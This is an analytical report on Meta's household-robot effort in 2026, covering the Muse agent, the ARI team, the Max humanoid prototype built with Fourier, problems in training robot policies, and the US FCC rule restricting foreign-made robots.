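1. An assistant is more useful if it can act in the physical world.
2. To act there, it needs a body.
3. The methods that improved language models will also improve robots.
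4. Therefore, a lab that is building personal superintelligence should work on robots.

### Is an assistant more useful if it can act?

Meta's experience with Muse, the personal AI agent it launched in September 2026, supports this. Alexandr Wang told Senra that Muse differs from most consumer AI because it does things for people instead of only chatting. He said on Cheeky Pint that his own Muse buys obscure teas every week from farms in Taiwan and Japan.

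The tea order also shows how much an assistant can do without a robot. Muse places the order, and growers and couriers do the physical work, but Muse can't make a cup of the tea. A robot adds the most for tasks that are impractical to hire someone for, such as wiping the table after every meal.

Alexandr Wang's account of making Muse suggests he might judge a robot by its reliability. In February he and Nat Friedman were excited by OpenClaw, an earlier personal agent, and their team built a prototype of Muse in a week or two. Making it reliable took another seven months. The team listed more than a hundred things a good agent should do and tested each version of the model on all of them. Many versions passed about 80 and failed about 20, which the team did not consider good enough to release. Wang thought people had given up on other agents because those agents were occasionally impressive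 but usually unreliable.

A household robot would have the same problem, with worse consequences. Suppose a robot puts away each dish correctly 99% of the time, and a full dishwasher holds 40 dishes. If the mistakes are independent, the robot would empty the dishwasher without a mistake about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). Some of the mistakes in the other loads would be broken glasses. To empty nine loads in ten without a mistake, the robot would have to put away each dish correctly about 99.7% of the time. So a robot that looks capable in a demonstration may still be less useful than an app, and Meta could spend years developing it before it helped anyone.

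### Does it need a body of its own?

Zuckerberg has usually said that people will use superintelligence through glasses. In a September 2025 interview with The Rundown AI, he called them "the ideal form factor for personal superintelligence" because they can see what the wearer sees. Two months earlier, he told investors that people without AI glasses might be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" (Fortune, 2025). An assistant in glasses can observe and advise, but the wearer still has to carry out any physical task.

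Advice from AI works well for some activities. Zuckerberg has put cameras in his gym so that Muse can watch him practise mixed martial arts and comment on his balance and hip position between rounds. He wants to do the fighting himself, so he needs advice. Advice is much less useful for laundry, which most people would rather not do at all. Alexandr Wang, speaking to Senra, distinguished between what people want to do and what they have to do. Glasses help with the former, and a robot could take over the latter.

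Some people need a machine to move for them. An assistant that explains how to lift a cup doesn't help someone who can't lift one. Meta's *Reimagining Independence*, published in July 2026, describes the University of Pittsburgh's use of Meta's vision models in assistive robotics.

In his post, Alexandr Wang used only the word "physical", while Xiaolong Wang wrote that the agent would be humanoid. A physical agent does not need a humanoid body. Two arms on a wheeled base could empty most dishwashers, and a wheelchair user might be better off with one arm fixed to the chair.

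A harder problem is reaching everyone, which is Meta's goal for personal superintelligence. Zuckerberg repeated that goal in August 2026, when he argued for empowering individuals instead of concentrating AI power among a few (Mion, 2026, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). Software suits the goal, but someone has to build, sell and repair every robot. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that people downloaded Muse more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. About 3.5 billion people use a Meta app each day, so even one robot for every thousand of them would mean 3.5 million machines. Meta's plan to supply software to other manufacturers would spread the work across more factories, but the robots would still reach far fewer people than Muse, at least for a long time.

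### Will the methods that improved language models work for robots?

Alexandr Wang has made a similar argument about vision. At the February summit he described SAM 3, a Meta model trained on billions of images to outline the objects in a picture. Researchers in India use it to outline tumours, and farmers can use the same technology on leaves to check crop health. He called this the beauty of general-purpose models. A robot also has to find the outline of a glass, so this skill should carry over fairly directly, though the robot needs more than the outline to know how to pick the glass up.

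Zuckerberg told Collison that Meta had trained its models on a lot of visual data, and that Muse, which he uses as a martial arts coach, can tell from still frames that he has too much weight on his back leg. He also described complaining to Muse that it had taken 30 seconds to give him feedback during a one-minute break. Even if a humanoid could see that it was off balance, it would fall if it waited that long to correct itself, so the fast policy that keeps it upright needs its own training.

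Yann LeCun's objection goes further. He has long argued that language models lack the grasp of the physical world that a capable machine needs. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to form a startup, and he has since raised money to build world models. His argument is plausible because writers leave out physical details that readers already know from experience, and more text of the same kind would leave out the same details. For example, someone who writes "she took the glass down from the shelf" doesn't say how heavy it was, how tightly she held it or what she did when it began to slip.

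LeCun has also criticised Alexandr Wang personally. *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* (Ngo, 2026) quotes LeCun telling the Financial Times that Alexandr Wang learns fast but has "no experience with research or how you practice research". His criticism concerns how to run a laboratory and doesn't bear much on whether language-model methods suit robots. Buying ARI also partly answers it, since Pinto and Xiaolong Wang had spent years running research groups. Alexandr Wang does have experience supplying data, which robotics is short of. Meta's *Alexandr Wang* credits Scale AI, the company he founded, with providing data for most of the industry's leading models.

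Others share LeCun's doubts. In July 2026 World Labs, which works on AI that understands three-dimensional space, bought the robotics simulation company SceniX. In *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, Li, Li and Casado (2026) discuss the purchase and why robots may need fundamentally different training from language models. They see simulation as a way to provide it.

The best reply is that the methods don't depend on text. Language models improved because developers trained large networks on huge amounts of varied data, and they can do the same with video, touch readings and robot movements. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence make roughly this argument in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. They favour a single network that turns camera pixels into robot actions, trained on as many kinds of task as possible. They disagree with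 World Labs about emphasis, because they think simulated data alone can't prepare a robot for real environments.

Leading AI companies have also moved beyond text. In June 2025, while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist, Meta released a model to help robots "understand the physical world and predict how it will respond to their actions", according to PYMNTS. An interview with a co-lead of Google's Gemini, listed in Metacast's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, has chapters on world models, robotics and testing an AI's knowledge of physics. So the disagreement is about whether models developed from today's chatbots can learn physics from enough video and robot data, or a different design is needed, as LeCun believes.

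The evidence so far supports LeCun about text and, to some extent, his opponents about methods. Physical Intelligence's robots learned from recordings of people only after training on plenty of varied robot data. That is encouraging for large-scale training, but the data had to come from the physical world first. If this holds generally, MSL's computing power and experience with large models will help the ARI team only once it has the right recordings.

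### Where robots rank among his priorities

Five weeks after welcoming ARI, Alexandr Wang told the Bloomberg Tech conference that health would be the main feature distinguishing Meta's next models. "Health is an area that we view as really critical," he said, as quoted in The News International's *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (2026). He also considered health Muse Spark's strongest area.

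Personal agents seem to rank higher still. Wang told Senra that they were among the top priorities in planning MSL's models, and that Muse was possibly one of Meta's most important products of the year. Health is part of this, since a health plan was his first example of personal superintelligence in February. Just under 200 people worked on Muse and its models, about ten times the number who came from ARI. The comparison is only a rough guide to scale because Meta's robot engineers mostly worked outside MSL.

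Zuckerberg shares this focus. In July he predicted that billions of people would have a personal AI agent within five years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*). Meta's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, had just fallen by 91%. Witman reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, had already warned Alexandr Wang that failure with the new models would be "very, very bad in financial terms". A household robot is unlikely to earn money soon, so it would be easier to cut than Muse.

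Robots may matter more to Wang than his interviews suggest. SuanNi lists bold, high-risk bets as one of his three principles for MSL, and robotics is such a bet. He also told Senra that Meta's best chance was in consumer AI, while much of the industry was chasing coding agents, and a robot that does housework is a consumer product. The Information reported that Meta was stepping up its work on home robots by the end of October. Even so, robots were probably a long-term project for MSL in 2026, behind agents and health.

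His most prominent statement of the autumn, a post called "Superintelligence is Arriving", didn't change this. He published it on 22 November, two days after an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI. According to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026), he wrote that the remaining barriers to AI surpassing people had less to do with raw intelligence than with specialised knowledge, experimentation and practical implementation. The article doesn't mention robotics, which would have been a good example of these barriers.

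Wang's post was mainly about people keeping control of AI. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as writing, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He also wanted technology that gives people more agency, and a robot that washes the dishes when asked would fit that aim. But a mistake by an AI model controlling a robot in someone's home could injure a person, so his concern about control applies to the ARI team's work at least as much as to Muse.

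## What is known of the work since, May to December 2026

Six months after Meta bought ARI, The Information reported that Meta had built a prototype humanoid called Max with the Chinese robotics company Fourier. The two companies were already working on a second version as part of a push to develop home robots. Most of the public details are about the robot's body, with much less about the software that moves it, which is the part the ARI team would work on.

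### The prototype

Meta and Fourier built Max in about three months, according to TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China’s Fourier* (2026). The robot is about five feet (1.5 m) tall and has speakers in its chest, a face that can mimic human expressions, and five-fingered hands that can pick up small objects. PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Nem megnyugtató gondolat, hogy Zuckerberg a kínaiakkal csinál humanioid robotokat* (2026) gives its weight as 48 kg and its onboard computer as Nvidia's Jetson Thor, and says Meta showed Max to employees at an internal event in late August.

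The five-fingered hands are slightly surprising, because Bosworth had doubted a year earlier that a robot needed an elaborate hand. Fourier may just have had a hand like this ready. It suits ARI's approach, because a person's finger movements need less conversion before a five-fingered hand can copy them.

Picking up small objects is the only physical task these accounts describe. The headline of Chen (2026), *Meta reportedly built a humanoid robot prototype that can do household chores*, describes a broader ability, but TechNode presents household work as the project's aim. It is unclear which objects Max picked up, how often it dropped them, or whether a person was steering it, as a person steered Sprout, the robot from Pinto's previous company.

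InternetUA's *Meta створила гуманоїда для ШІ Muse* (2026) also lists cameras and sensors that recognise gestures from up to 3 metres away and voices from up to 5 metres. InternetUA took these figures from another Ukrainian outlet, which took them from The Information, so the original report may have described them as design goals.

### How well supported the account is

PCWPlus and InternetUA both give the robot's weight as 48 kg, and every outlet that gives a height puts it at about 1.5 m. These outlets all relied on The Information, so their agreement does not independently confirm the figures. The Information cited unnamed people familiar with the project, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to AsiaOne's *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026).

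PCWPlus reports that Meta confirmed the collaboration, described it as research and experimentation, and said it did not plan to sell these machines. Fourier was more guarded, telling the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that it would share any updates through official channels (Liu and Tao, 2026, *Meta’s reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity*). The partnership is therefore fairly certain, but reports of Max's specifications and the plans for its successor still depend on unnamed sources.

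Liu and Tao also found some evidence that doesn't come from The Information. In September Meta advertised for a robotics supplier development engineer in Shanghai, and in October for a product design engineer in Shenzhen to join Meta Robotics Studio. The Shenzhen job runs from early design to mass production. Neither advertisement proves anything about Fourier, but a company that only wanted a few research robots would have little need for someone with mass-production skills in Shenzhen.

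### A body for Muse

Bosworth has described humanoids inside Meta as the "physical embodiment" of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, according to TMTPost's *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身”*. Meta ultimately aims to make a consumer product but has set no launch date. Pal (2026), in *Meta is already working on its second-gen humanoid robot*, considers a household launch far off.

Muse came out on 8 September, less than two weeks after employees saw Max at the end of August. It works through a chat window, and users can name their agent and design an avatar for it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A robot would give that agent a physical presence. This may explain why so much of Max's reported equipment, including an expressive face and a set of speakers, is for communicating with people rather than for chores such as unloading a dishwasher.

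None of this shows that Muse has ever controlled Max. The agent runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which is close enough for deciding that the table needs clearing but much too far away for keeping a robot upright. If the home's internet connection fails while Max is carrying a plate, the robot still has to balance, hold on to the plate and put it down safely, so the software for those tasks has to run on the robot.

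The Muse link connects the robot more closely to MSL, whose models power the agent. In 2025 Bosworth talked about MSL mainly as a source of world models for robot hands. By the autumn of 2026 he also saw the robot as a way to extend an MSL product into the home.

### What Max needs from a control team

Training policies for Max in simulation requires an accurate simulated copy of the robot, including the weight of each limb, the strength of each motor and the delay in each sensor. Fourier could presumably supply most of these figures. Engineers would then have to test the policy on a real Max and correct the simulation wherever the simulated robot behaved differently from the real one.

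The policy also has to be small enough for the onboard computer. Suppose this computer can read 200 gigabytes from its memory each second (a round number, not Jetson Thor's specification). A model with 5 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 5 gigabytes and would take at least 25 milliseconds to read once. A policy that issues 50 commands a second has only 20 milliseconds for each command. The smallest version of Nvidia's SONIC tracker, with 1.2 million parameters, would take a few millionths of a second to read. Max could therefore run a large model on board only if a small policy handled balance.

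Jetson Thor is a common choice for this kind of robot. The Rundown AI reports that NEO, a humanoid from the startup 1X, also uses it, with behaviours trained in simulation. The computer is therefore unlikely to set Max apart, and Meta would need better models or better training data to do that.

Some of that data has to be recorded on Max itself. TechNode refers to research "units", so Meta probably has more than one. If it had five, and operators recorded six hours a day on each for the roughly 45 working days between late August and the end of October, it would have about 1,350 hours of data. That would be plenty for teaching a few chores, but small compared with the tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations used to train Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6.

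### What Max 2 would do to trained policies

Meta and Fourier began work on Max 2 in September, weeks after employees saw the first version. According to Liu and Tao, the plans include a redesigned torso, more capable hands, a projector and added sensors for climbing stairs. Each change affects in a different way the policies trained on the first Max.

Suppose Max's upper body weighs 25 kg and the redesign moves its centre of mass 2 cm forward. To hold the torso level, the waist motor has to supply an extra 25 × 9.8 × 0.02 = 4.9 newton metres. If the joint has a stiffness of 100 newton metres per radian, it settles about 0.05 radians, or nearly 3 degrees, further from its target. A shoulder 50 cm above the waist would then be about 2.5 cm out of place, and the hand would move with it, which could be enough to knock over the glass the robot was reaching for.

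In practice, a policy can detect that the robot is leaning and partly correct the lean. Developers also vary the robot's physics during training, so a small change in weight may do little harm. If the change does cause problems, they can update the simulated robot and retrain the policy without recording anything new.

Stair climbing needs more work. A policy trained without the new sensors has no input for their readings, so engineers would have to simulate both the sensors and the stairs. Motion recordings may not help much, because tracker developers often throw out clips of people climbing stairs.

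Changing the hands will probably take the most work. If the old hand has 12 motors and the new one has 14, a policy with 12 finger outputs can't control two of the new hand's motors. Engineers can add outputs, but they still have to teach the policy to use them, and every demonstration recorded with the old hand shows fingers that don't match the new ones. Retraining in simulation won't fully replace new recordings, because simulated finger contact is too unreliable.

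This strengthens the founders' argument for human data. A recording of someone drying a glass is just as useful after the robot gets new hands, because only the software that converts the movement has to change. Robot data would still be necessary, since EgoVLA failed at every task without it. Data from earlier robots would also remain useful, because Physical Intelligence found that data from other kinds of robot can make human recordings more useful. For a company that redesigns its robot every few months, the sensible approach is probably to keep a large store of human recordings and collect a smaller amount of data on each new robot.

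### The ARI team's part

Nothing in the coverage from TechNode, PCWPlus, Liu and Tao, or The Information links the ARI team to Max. The first three give detailed accounts of the robot but do not mention ARI, Pinto or Xiaolong Wang. The Information's topic tags for its article include Bosworth, Fourier, Muse and Tesla's Optimus, but not ARI or MSL.

It mentions only people from the product side. Liu and Tao report that members of Meta's robotics team travelled to China, where Li-Chen Miller, now vice president in charge of robotics products, worked at Fourier's Shanghai factory for nearly two months. This fits the division of work Meta described in May, in which the studio built the robot and the ARI team worked on models in MSL.

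The team's absence from these stories is weak evidence that it had no part in Max, because reporters writing a short item about a robot with an expressive face have little reason to mention 20 people who write control software. A paper or talk showing an ARI policy running on Max would be much stronger evidence that the team was involved.

The ARI team probably did not contribute much to the first version of Max, because they had little time. If Meta and Fourier finished it just before the August event, they started in late May, a few weeks after the team arrived. If they finished it earlier, the team had even less time. New arrivals at a large company could have advised on the design or adapted an existing controller, but they could hardly have built a new robot model from scratch.

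TMTPost reports that Max has an independent motion-control platform, but does not say who wrote the software or what it is independent of. Fourier is a likely author, since it began with rehabilitation robots in 2015 and had released several humanoids before Max, including the GR-3 and the open-source N1. Reusing its existing software would help explain how the partners finished a working robot in three months.

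Xiaolong Wang's group already knew some of Fourier's hardware, having run Open-TeleVision on the company's GR-1 in 2024. The team would be a natural choice for work on Max 2, whose better hands call for the dexterity that ARI specialised in, but this is only an inference from the team's expertise. Bloomberg reported in May that the team would work closely with the studio, but no one has publicly said what came of that plan for Max.

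### Does Meta still want to supply other robot makers?

Meta originally planned to license software to other manufacturers. Max is consistent with that plan, because Meta always expected to build prototypes for testing. Particle.news' *Meta Confirms Humanoid Robotics Bet, Reveals ‘Metabot’ and Software‑First Platform* describes the earlier Metabot as a "reference system", meaning a robot that shows other companies what the software requires. Max could have the same purpose. Fourier could become the first licensee, since it sells its own robots.

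Still, Meta's emphasis seems to have moved towards a product of its own. A reference robot doesn't need to embody Meta's consumer agent, and the goal of a finished consumer product goes beyond testing. The Shenzhen advertisement also suggests this shift. Bosworth's remark that he didn't care about being the hardware manufacturer is compatible with it if Fourier or another company makes a robot that Meta designs and sells.

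Meta could both build its own robot and license its software to other robot makers, as Google does with Pixel phones and Android. Part of the extra work would fall to the ARI team or whoever else trains the models. They could fit some policies closely to Meta's own robot, but licensing would require policies that work on many different bodies, and few people can develop either kind. Max suggests that Meta would put its own robot first if it had to choose.

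### The US rule on foreign-made robots

A Chinese partner creates a serious problem for selling that robot in the United States. On 28 July 2026, about a month before Max's internal debut, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted a class of robots made abroad, which it calls "advanced robotic devices". It put them on its Covered List, which names equipment that the government considers a national security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them. According to an FCC (2026) fact sheet, new models on the list generally can't get authorisation. Models that the FCC approved earlier can stay on sale.

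The government is concerned that networked robots could collect data on Americans or that someone could take them over remotely, according to the FCC's public notice (2026). The concern is reasonable for a machine with cameras that walks around a home. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the government also cited a 2026 security flaw that exposed camera feeds and interior maps from thousands of household robots.

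The rule applies to ground robots that can operate at a distance from a person, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) and have sensors, a network connection and software to control them. A commercial version of Max would almost certainly be covered. Being an American company and designing the robot in California wouldn't help Meta. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that a robot designed in the United States but assembled abroad would probably still count as foreign.

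To count as domestic, a robot has to be made in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65% of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. A US-made robot with $20,000 of components, including $6,000 of Chinese motors and hands, would pass in 2028 and fail in 2029 if all its other components were American. The origin of Meta's models doesn't affect the result, because the test concerns manufacturing and components.

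Morrison Foerster adds that commercially available off-the-shelf products don't have to pass the component test. Meta might therefore be able to assemble a robot in the United States from mostly Chinese parts. But it is unclear whether a new robot could qualify as commercially available before Meta had permission to sell it.

Otherwise, Meta could ask the Department of War, the US defence department, for a Conditional Approval. The origin of the software does matter here, because Meta would have to state where the robot's design and onboard software were developed. Models from the ARI team would presumably help the application more than Fourier's would. Meta would also have to submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a product that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers,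 even with such a plan. Applications close on 1 January 2028, which may well be before Meta has a product to submit.

The rule doesn't stop Meta from developing robots in Shanghai. It is less clear how easily Meta could bring new prototypes to its American laboratories, because most electronics need authorisation before import, and neither law firm discusses research robots. If Max 2 had to stay in China, the ARI team would have to travel there or work with it remotely, which would make it harder to cooperate as closely as Meta promised in May.

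The licensing plan has the same problem whenever a partner builds in China. Meta had talked to Unitree, one of the best-known Chinese makers, about its platform. Unitree could keep selling models that the FCC had already authorised, but hardware changes may need new approval. The FCC has waived its restrictions until at least 2029 for software updates that reduce harm to consumers. The waiver might cover a control policy that stops a robot from falling on people, but probably not one that teaches it to fold laundry.

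The most realistic solution is to develop the robot with Fourier and manufacture the American version in the United States. 1X already builds NEO in Hayward, California, in a factory that can produce 10,000 robots in its first year. It makes its own motors and batteries, partly to depend less on Chinese suppliers. Meta could afford a similar factory, but it would lose much of the cost advantage that probably attracted it to Fourier. New American-made motors would behave slightly differently from the Chinese ones, so the control team would have to recheck its policies. The government could still relax the rule, as it did for some drones within two weeks of listing them.

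Beijing could also interfere. In April 2026 it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved its headquarters to Singapore (Fortune, 2026). A joint prototype is much less sensitive than an acquisition, and Liu and Tao's Global Times article suggests that Chinese state media approve of this one. It quotes an expert calling decoupling "simply unrealistic". But Meta would be taking a risk if its only robot depended on a single Chinese partner.
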